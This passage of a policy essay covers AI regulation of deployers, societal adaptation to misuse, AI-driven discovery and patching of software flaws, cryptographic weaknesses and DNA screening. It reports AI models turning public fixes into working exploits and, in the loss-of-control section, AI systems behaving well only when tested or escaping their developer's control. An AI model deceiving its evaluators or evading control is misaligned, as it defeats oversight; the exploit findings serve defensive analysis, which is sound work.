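Several assumptions also limit how far the game applies to AI policy. The application firm can add to the developer's safety work but cannot undo it, which rules out dangerous fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Both firms obey the law. The developer has no competitors, so the application firm cannot switch to a free open-weight model. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the work does not measure the effect of any existing law. He compares the result to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who might then become less careful.

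The American state laws regulate developers but not deployers, so they do not create the arrangement that backfires. A legislature would risk creating it by replacing those laws with mild duties for deployers. Adding duties for deployers while keeping those for developers avoids the problem, at least in the game, if the duties are set at suitable levels.

### The cost of covering many more firms

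The main objection to duties for deployers is that so many companies would have to comply. Suppose one rule costs ten frontier developers $10 million each per year, and another costs 100,000 ordinary businesses $5,000 each per year. The first rule costs $100 million a year in total. The second costs $500 million and requires the regulator to supervise 100,000 firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, as their example. Texas legislators considered it seriously until mid-March 2025, and legislators in at least a dozen states proposed similar bills. HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, or to services such as banking, insurance and education.

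An assessment may be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, but the bill's definition of a decision also covered smaller choices along the way. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Even using a chatbot to draft the job description might have counted. The employer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which the exemption they mention would seem to protect, but a larger employer would face the same problem.

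They expect such duties to discourage companies from adopting AI, partly because deployers would have to answer technical questions that even experts find difficult. Companies that went ahead would probably leave decisions about AI to senior managers, and employees would have less freedom to experiment. HB 1709 never took effect, so these predictions are untested. Still, the example is persuasive about that bill, whose definition was so broad that many harmless uses would have required paperwork.

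The EU has had trouble putting its broad use-based rules into practice. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Hadfield observes that the Act leaves many details of these duties, such as what a risk-management system must contain, to private standard-setting bodies. Companies can hardly be sure they are complying until those details are set.

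The same amendment introduced the nudification ban, which began to apply a little over four months later. A ban is easier to introduce than a system of assessments, because most companies can comply by doing nothing. The contrast suggests that how easily a rule can be introduced depends less on how many firms it covers than on how much each firm must do to comply.

The objection applies less to duties for hosts, since far fewer companies host large models for others than use AI in their business. A legislature could base deployers' duties on what their AI agents have permission to do. A chain of bakeries that drafts job advertisements with a chatbot would have no new duties, while a payroll company whose agent can move its clients' money would have to limit the agent's access, keep records and be able to shut the agent down.

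## Adaptation: reducing harm once a capability has spread

Neither a developer nor a host can stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. But to steal money from a company with it, that person still has to fool an employee and get a payment past a bank, and the employer and the bank can both make this harder. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation.

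### Two ways to reduce the same risk

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. A measure counts as adaptation if it would reduce the harm while the capability still exists and the same people have it. A company's spam filter counts, but a filter on a chatbot's own answers does not, because it changes what users can get from the model. Bernardi and colleagues call measures like the chatbot filter "capability-modifying". Other examples are training a model to refuse requests, delaying its release and banning customers, which are the main things a frontier developer can do about misuse.

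Climate policy has a similar division. Countries cut emissions to limit climate change, and they also build flood defences against the change that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt. A country that installs better spam filters has adapted to one threat. It is resilient if it can also notice the next threat, find a response and put it in place.

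Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as falling costs let more organisations build capable models. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Rules tied to a fixed level of capability would therefore cover smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually private individuals.

Restricting a capability also limits its good uses. A model that knows no virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and to scientists who study diseases. If a society could defend itself well enough against engineered diseases, it could safely leave more of that knowledge in models. Bernardi and colleagues still consider measures aimed at models crucial, and their main worry about their paper is that readers will take it as a reason to neglect those measures.

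### From capability to harm

An AI capability leads to harm through a chain of five steps. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the chain with a criminal who wants secret files from an arms manufacturer and tries to get them by spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that writes persuasive messages | Training the model to refuse |
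| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Limited release, bans on abusive customers |
| Use | The criminal sends tailored messages to the manufacturer's staff | *Avoidance:* hiding staff contact details, credible threats of punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets the files | *Defence:* staff training, warnings about suspicious messages, tighter access to files |
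| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon or exploits its weaknesses | *Remedy:* planting false documents among the real ones |

The last three rows are forms of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Criminal penalties count as avoidance even though courts impose them afterwards, because their main value is deterring future crimes. Remedies usually have to be prepared before the harm occurs. The manufacturer has to plant its false documents before the theft, just as a hospital has to install a backup generator before an attack on the power grid.

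The chain also covers accidents, where nobody intends the harm.

To adapt repeatedly, a society has to go through a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Find and evaluate possible responses.
3. Put the best ones in place and measure whether they work.

In the phishing case, a government might learn from a developer's tests that a new model can write convincing messages in bulk. It could then compare staff training with tighter access to files, help manufacturers adopt whichever works better, and check whether criminals still get in. It would then repeat the cycle for whatever risk remains.

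Much of the information for the first step comes from developers, so the transparency and incident-reporting duties in frontier laws can help with adaptation as well as with controlling the models. But information is not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### What three modest improvements can do

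An invented example shows how the three kinds of adaptation combine. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a year against a country's businesses, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The businesses lose $10 million a year.

A cheap AI model then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts. If nothing else changes, 500 succeed and the annual loss rises to $100 million. Suppose the country responds by halving each of the three numbers:

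- Avoidance reduces the attempts from 10,000 to 5,000.
- Defence reduces the success rate from 5% to 2.5%, so 125 attempts succeed.
- Remedy, such as faster recovery of stolen payments, reduces the loss per success to $100,000.

The annual loss falls to $12.5 million. No single measure cut the loss by more than half, but together they removed seven-eighths of it, so it would be worth spending up to $87.5 million a year on them. The businesses are still slightly worse off than before the model spread, because diffusion multiplied the loss by ten and halving three numbers divides it by only eight.

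The calculation assumes that each measure works equally well whatever the others do, which may be too optimistic. The threat of prison might deter only clumsy criminals, whose attempts would have failed anyway. The remaining 5,000 attempts would then still include all 500 successful ones. Halving the success rate and the loss per success would leave a total loss of $25 million, twice as much as in the first calculation.

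### The adaptation buffer

Such measures take time to put in place. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the time available an "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers cannot yet do it.

Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters, however large those clusters become. A government that wants to stop novices from making smallpox has to restrict that ability, which gets cheaper to develop every year after it first appears. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone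 with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Toner concludes that trying to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom, but supports limited efforts to delay it. The buffer can also start earlier if developers and governments forecast capabilities better. For instance, some developers run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

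Rules for developers can lengthen the buffer. A duty to test models and share the results gives defenders earlier warning, and a duty to guard against theft and copying can delay the capability's spread. Suppose hospitals need ten months to replace a type of software that a new model can break into, and an open-weight model will match the new one five months after its release. If the hospitals first hear of the danger on release day, they will be exposed for five months. If the developer has to warn them three months before release, and better security delays the open-weight match by two months, they will finish just in time.

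The same rules achieve much less if the hospitals ignore the warning. The attacks then start two months later, but the hospitals are still running the same old software.

A large effort of this kind was under way in autumn 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent series of disclosures, which some people called "Black October", of flaws that frontier AI systems had found in core internet infrastructure. Ball expects other capabilities with both good and harmful uses to follow soon, each with its own urgent project, and expects those projects to overlap. If they do, the same officials and experts would have to deal with several threats at once, so a buffer long enough for one threat may be too short.

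Toner is also not confident that the strategy will work if AI advances very quickly. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

### Should resilience come before restricting access?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They say governments should put resilience at the centre of AI policy and reject "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open-weight ones.

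They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and that enforcement would have to become more intrusive as the cost of building models fell. They also think restricting access creates new dangers. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, as when computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a country that relies on keeping a model secret will be badly prepared if the model leaks.

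Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that experts disagree about whether AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, and they don't expect evidence to settle the matter soon. They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whoever is right. They think early warning systems and stronger defences meet this test, but a ban on open-weight models does not.

They restated the case in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that restrictions can delay access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most, so the urgent task is to prepare for its arrival. They also point to software tools that have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, yet they became a standard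 part of cyber defence.

The resilience approach conflicts with existing frontier laws less than it may seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as resilience measures, and California's law contains all three. In the 2026 essay, they accept that well-run government tests before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They mainly disagree with people who want long-term controls on who may build, publish or use powerful models.

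AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI's effects will be gradual. The project, a group of forecasters, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, with results that would overwhelm any plan based on earlier technologies. It also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for diagnosing sepsis, but in a study the project cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

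This is a good reply to the claim that consequential uses of AI will spread slowly. It does less to weaken the case for resilience against misuse, because Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker can skip the long process by which organisations adopt new technology. The harm from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on whether defenders prepare.

Their argument about biological weapons is less convincing. They say that existing defences, such as restricting dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. These defences may well be useful, but a society may need much more of them. In the fraud example, losses rose tenfold even though the criminals used no new methods.

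Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also politically difficult. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government often handles badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on emergency powers, which is reasonable as a long-term aim. But if the government cannot carry out a resilience programme in the next year or two, a few months' delay may be the best protection available in the meantime.

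### When attacking is much cheaper than defending

Adaptation may also cost far more than the attacks it is meant to stop. Suppose an automated attack costs $100 per target and a country has 10,000 small clinics, each of which would need to spend $20,000 on better security. An attacker could target every clinic for $1 million, while protecting them all would cost $200 million.

The defence could still be worthwhile, since the attacks might cost patients and clinics more than $200 million. But many clinics would not pay for it, because each sees only a small chance of being harmed. If the clinics use the same software, its supplier may be able to fix the flaw for all of them at once. A $2 million repair would then cost $200 per clinic, provided they all installed it.

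Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more is hard to predict. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an article in the AI Resilience newsletter by one of the paper's co-authors, says this is why the debate over releasing models rests more on ideology than on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. But they concede in the later essay that the early internet completely upset the balance for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

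The newest AI models can only partly protect people against weaker ones. Toner considers the argument that they could always do this, for example by designing vaccines against viruses that an older model helped to create. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. A vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured, however quickly a model designs it.

### Harms that cannot be reversed

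A business can recover from fraud and improve its defences before the next attempt, but adaptation is much weaker when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of success. (These figures are invented.) The chance of at least one success in a year is about 10%. If a more widely available model leads to 100 attempts a year, the chance rises to 63%. Halving both the number of attempts and the success rate lowers it to 22%, which is a large improvement but still more than double the original 10%. If the risk stayed at 22% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years would be 92%.

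Remedies such as vaccines and protective equipment could save many lives after an outbreak, but they can't help people who die before the remedies arrive. The cycle of adaptation also works less well for rare catastrophes. Its last step is to see whether a defence worked and then improve it, but a society may learn that its defence was inadequate only when the catastrophe happens. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that some harms may become permanent if a society fails to act even for a short time.

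This strengthens the case for restricting access to the most dangerous biological capabilities, at least while defences are poor, but it doesn't make permanent restriction any easier to enforce. Toner accepts that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but still rejects indefinite restriction because she thinks it would fail. If she is right, the months gained by a restriction are most valuable when governments use them to build defences that would already work against a first attack.

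### Loss of control

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of loss of control, in which people gradually hand important decisions to AI. In this scenario, company boards, ministries and military commanders rely on AI because it seems to make better decisions than people do. Eventually its work becomes too complicated for humans to check, and it makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective oversight.

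Adaptation has a clear role here because the danger comes from how institutions use AI. Legislators could limit automation in critical roles until a system has been shown to be trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials. They could also require human approval for some decisions, as a 2023 bill in the US Congress proposed for launching nuclear weapons. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from its position. Bernardi and colleagues also list research to make AI systems act as people wish, but this changes the systems themselves, so it hardly fits their definition of adaptation.

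A model that escapes its developer's control before release is a different problem, because the capability has not yet spread to anyone else and there is no period of gradual spread in which to prepare. Good security at other organisations could limit the damage, and might have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But a much more capable system could look for ways around those defences, and a remedy works only while people still have the power to apply it. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself.

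Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, arguing that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has done well at lesser ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them from a shop, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument is persuasive for systems that misunderstand instructions, but less so for systems that behave well because they are being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to address during development and deployment. If they are right, the main protection has to come from developers, and a government that wants to ensure they provide it will need some rules for them.

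They also admit that some of the measures they favour, including the release of open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is much harder with a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded than with a subsidy or a regulation.

### Who pays for resilience, and what the word covers

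The largest private pledge for AI resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the original announcement from October 2025, divides a $25 billion commitment between "health and curing diseases" and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, did not say how much would go to each or by when. Some news reports have misdescribed the pledge. For example, ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* presents the whole $25 billion as a commitment to resilience.

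The Foundation has since given nearer-term figures. In March 2026, it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, two of which fall outside the $25 billion pledge (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). In June, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 0.5% of the pledge, but about 17 times the $7.6 million the non-profit gave out in 2024 (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In September, the Foundation announced at least $125 million more for scientific datasets as part of its health work (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

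How much of the resilience money pays for adaptation depends on what "resilience" means. ITPro consulted more than 50 experts and found no agreement on a definition. Specialists in data recovery used the word for restoring a system after an AI agent had damaged it, while people who work on governance meant being able to prove to regulators what an agent had done. The OpenAI Foundation's definition is also broader than Bernardi and colleagues'. The foundation's four initial areas are biological defence, cyber defence, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, which includes research on making models behave as intended. That research may be very valuable, but it changes models, so a government that counted it as adaptation could overestimate how well prepared its hospitals and power companies were.

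The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and Taylor wrote that the Foundation would have more to give as the company succeeded. Its grants are still just as useful to a hospital that needs better security, but this dependence is a reason not to let one company's fortunes determine how much a country spends on its defences. It is also a reason to be careful about relying on the Foundation to support independent testing of AI models, as it plans to do, because those models include OpenAI's own.

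## Strengthening cyber and biological defences

Much of the work of protecting a hospital's computers or stopping an epidemic falls to people outside the AI companies. Software makers fix flaws in their programs, and hospitals install the fixes. DNA manufacturers decide which orders to fill, and health agencies watch for outbreaks. Rules for frontier developers can give these people warning and time, but can't replace their work. In cyber defence, events since April 2026 have shown fairly precisely where that work is held up.

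### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone finds it, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for the program). The maintainer writes and tests a fix, or patch, and puts it into a new release. Everyone who runs the program then has to install that release. By convention, the finder publishes the details of the flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes sooner.

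Finding flaws used to be the slowest part of securing software, but AI can now find them faster than people can check and patch them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using the Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these serious ones and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

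The last figure is low partly because many of the reports were recent. But serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Little had improved by the project's fifth month. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger. Of 26,153 findings, about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard put the number fixed at 421, still under 2% of the findings. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the counts come from Anthropic's records.

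These percentages overstate the danger because the total includes minor and unconfirmed findings. Among the flaws in the ledger with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) reports that only three of Mythos's discoveries warranted their own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that most of the rest were less severe.

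Installing patches takes more time. Anthropic estimates, according to SecurityWeek, that a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, and that they are typically not forced to restart until day 11.

| Step | Who does it | Where time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Researchers using AI models | Very little; models find flaws faster than people can check them |
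| Check and report it | Security experts | About 90% of Glasswing's findings had not reached a maintainer after five months |
| Write and test a patch | Maintainers, often volunteers | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw |
| Release it | Software maker | Up to a week or more, depending on the release schedule |
| Install it | Everyone who runs the software | About 11 days on well-managed Windows computers, and often far longer elsewhere |

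Finding more flaws doesn't help with the later steps, such as fixing them. Suppose a restricted model finds 100 flaws in a project in a week, and the project's volunteers can fix 10 a month. If a downloadable model can find the same flaws six months later, the volunteers will have fixed 60 by then, and attackers could use the model to find the other 40. With enough help to fix 17 a month, the volunteers would finish in time.

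### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. It is dangerous because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes real attacks on two programming tools that began 20 hours and under 10 hours after the flaws became public.

Anthropic measured how well its models could exploit this gap. It reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help, and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows. The model finished the Windows exploits within 18 hours, before any of the managed computers would have received the update. At the time, only vetted customers could use Mythos Preview.

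Epoch AI then tried something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It could use only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user who merely visited the attacker's page could have lost private files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

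That figure is the cost of repeating the attack once the setup is done. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A criminal would also have to pay for some of that, but only once.

Faster patching would not have fully solved the problem either, because the attacks on the most recent versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent, but Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

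None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the work. Epoch had described it as a security exercise, but apart from that description its requests looked just like an attacker's. To stop criminals without also stopping researchers, a host would therefore have needed to know who the customer was.

Axios reported that Z.ai had announced it would wait two weeks before publishing the model's weights. An open-source maintainer needs about that long to patch one serious flaw.

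Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly. Suppose that fixes become public evenly through the week, that each ships in the next weekly release, and that attackers need two days to turn a fix into an attack. They would then have an attack ready before the release for five in seven fixes. With daily releases, every fix would ship before a two-day attack was ready, but if attackers needed only 12 hours, they would still be ready in time for half of the fixes. Users would also have to install each update promptly.

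### Who gets the strongest models first

Early-access programs are meant to let defenders repair software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic began one such program, Glasswing, on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software much of the internet depends on. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

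It makes sense to start with such companies, because one repair at Cloudflare protects all its customers. But a hospital or town council that only runs other people's software benefits indirectly, when a maintainer releases a patch and its own staff install it. Outside researchers also had little opportunity to check the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws remain open, but faster repairs could shorten it.

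OpenAI's Daybreak programme is broader. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces.

Some public agencies have used this access well. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers have published fixes for all of them. Poland's national response team found six in a router manufacturer's software, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks the team had observed (OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*). These are far fewer than Glasswing's thousands, but each agency followed the flaws it found through to a published fix.

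OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits to write patches for open-source projects. By 25 October they had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). This ratio is much better than Glasswing's, probably because OpenAI and Trail of Bits offer repairs along with their findings. However, Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had introduced 21 new faults, mostly in how the programs worked, although none broke a security protection. Operators therefore have a reason to test a patch before installing it on a power station.

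Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders will eventually win. It says attackers used to benefit from flaws that took months of skilled human work to find, but once machines can find those flaws cheaply, the software's makers can find them first. This is plausible for a browser with a full-time security team and weekly updates. The US National Academies take a similar view of the long run but expect attackers to benefit more in the near term, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. They also say defenders' later advantage depends on investment and better incentives.

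### Water systems, hospitals and power companies

Operators of critical infrastructure are in a much weaker position than Mozilla. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that they have long lacked the money, staff and time for good security. On 3 September OpenAI promised them $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months, starting in the United States. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers among the first to get access.

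The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even if they received all of it, each would get about $20,000. A small utility with no programmer might use a model to find a flaw and still have nobody to repair it. OpenAI seems aware of this, because the offer includes training and technical support. It is also running a pilot that gives a first group of defenders hands-on help, through an organisation that shares threat information with thousands of public bodies.

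The executive order of 2 June created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws. It is also meant to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*.

In August more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They asked governments to pay for better security at hospitals and utilities, and AI developers to contribute access, money and training. Seemant Sehgal, who runs a security company, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions* that some signatories would be paid to supply the tools and that some build the models that make attacks easier. Sehgal would want to know whether a hospital receives money it can spend as it likes or a discount on a particular product. The question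 is fair because many hospitals may need to hire a technician or replace an old server more than they need a model.

OpenAI's October blueprint for cyber defence partly meets the objection. Besides giving defenders advanced AI, OpenAI wants governments to help modernise defences, strengthen public institutions, and deal with the decades-old problems of insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded maintenance and recovery. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave much the same advice in June, encouraging organisations to use AI but putting basic security first (Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks*).

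An operator who accepts all this advice still has to decide where to begin. To help, RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) proposes a series of technical meetings. In cycles of four to six weeks, practitioners from different sectors would review what AI can now do with code, study the results of Glasswing and Daybreak, and write concrete guidance for operators. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, four to seven cycles could finish before anyone could download a model with a new capability. That is quick by the standards of government advice. But the meetings would not repair any software, and a utility with one overworked technician may not have time to read new guidance every month.

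Opinions differ on how far operators should rely on AI. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI must be deeply embedded in collective defences. Frontier models would find flaws, and technical experts would fix them, often with the models' help. In December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its failures. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure could spread from AI to these services or from them to AI. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to build in safeguards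 now, before the systems become too expensive to change.

The two positions are compatible if operators distinguish between the jobs they give to AI. A water company can have a model search a copy of its control software for flaws without letting the model run its pumps. The pumps will then keep running if the model stops working. Connecting a model directly to the pumps to detect attacks faster would be much riskier. Operators can also lose access to a model for political reasons, as Anthropic's customers learned from the export directive in June.

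### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A patch for Firefox can reach most users within days, but some repairs require changes to almost every computer system in the world. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single company caused them or can fix them for everyone else.

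The two developers did roughly what a frontier law might require. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and strengthened the safeguards on their models. These steps make it harder for others to learn of the weaknesses but do not fix them. The fix is for everyone who runs an affected system to switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the new US standards for these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

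OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027. New equipment for America's most sensitive government systems must support these methods from 1 January 2027, and an executive order earlier in 2026 brought forward the general federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*). Britain's timetable gives large organisations until 2028 to have a plan and until 2035 to complete it (Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). If another laboratory rediscovered the weaknesses at the end of 2027, a British company on that timetable might still need more than seven years to finish. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster.

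The change takes so long because cryptography is built into so many products. An organisation first has to find where it uses the old methods, which may be in door locks, medical devices and programs whose makers have gone out of business. Some devices check their own software with a method fixed in the hardware, so their owners have to replace them. The National Security Agency therefore wants operators of sensitive systems to list what they use, buy only equipment that supports the new methods and plan for replacements (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, quoted by The Free Press Journal, warns that infrastructure operators and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough.

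Some of the harm may be impossible to repair. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a spy intercepted a hospital's encrypted records in 2026 and the hospital changed its cryptography in 2030, the change would protect only what it sent afterwards.

The new methods may eventually need replacing too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside experts consider the attack very far from practical and advise organisations to continue moving to the new methods. They also recommend systems that can easily switch methods, so that a future discovery would require an update rather than another ten-year programme.

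*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are probably right, since a pause would bind only the companies that observed it. But every discovery gives spies something new to steal, and most defenders cannot act on it for years. The case for continuing the research is much stronger if governments also pay for the migration to more secure cryptography.

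### How DNA screening works

Biological defence has at least one checkpoint that most modern attackers would have trouble avoiding. Making a dangerous virus or toxin requires physical material, which a company may have to supply. Researchers routinely order synthetic DNA online by sending a company a sequence of letters that represent the DNA's chemical units. The company then makes the DNA and posts it to them. Screening means checking these orders before filling them, and it has two parts.

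The first is a check of the sequence, in which software compares the order with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a match does not prove bad intent, and an expert on the company's staff has to judge whether it matters.

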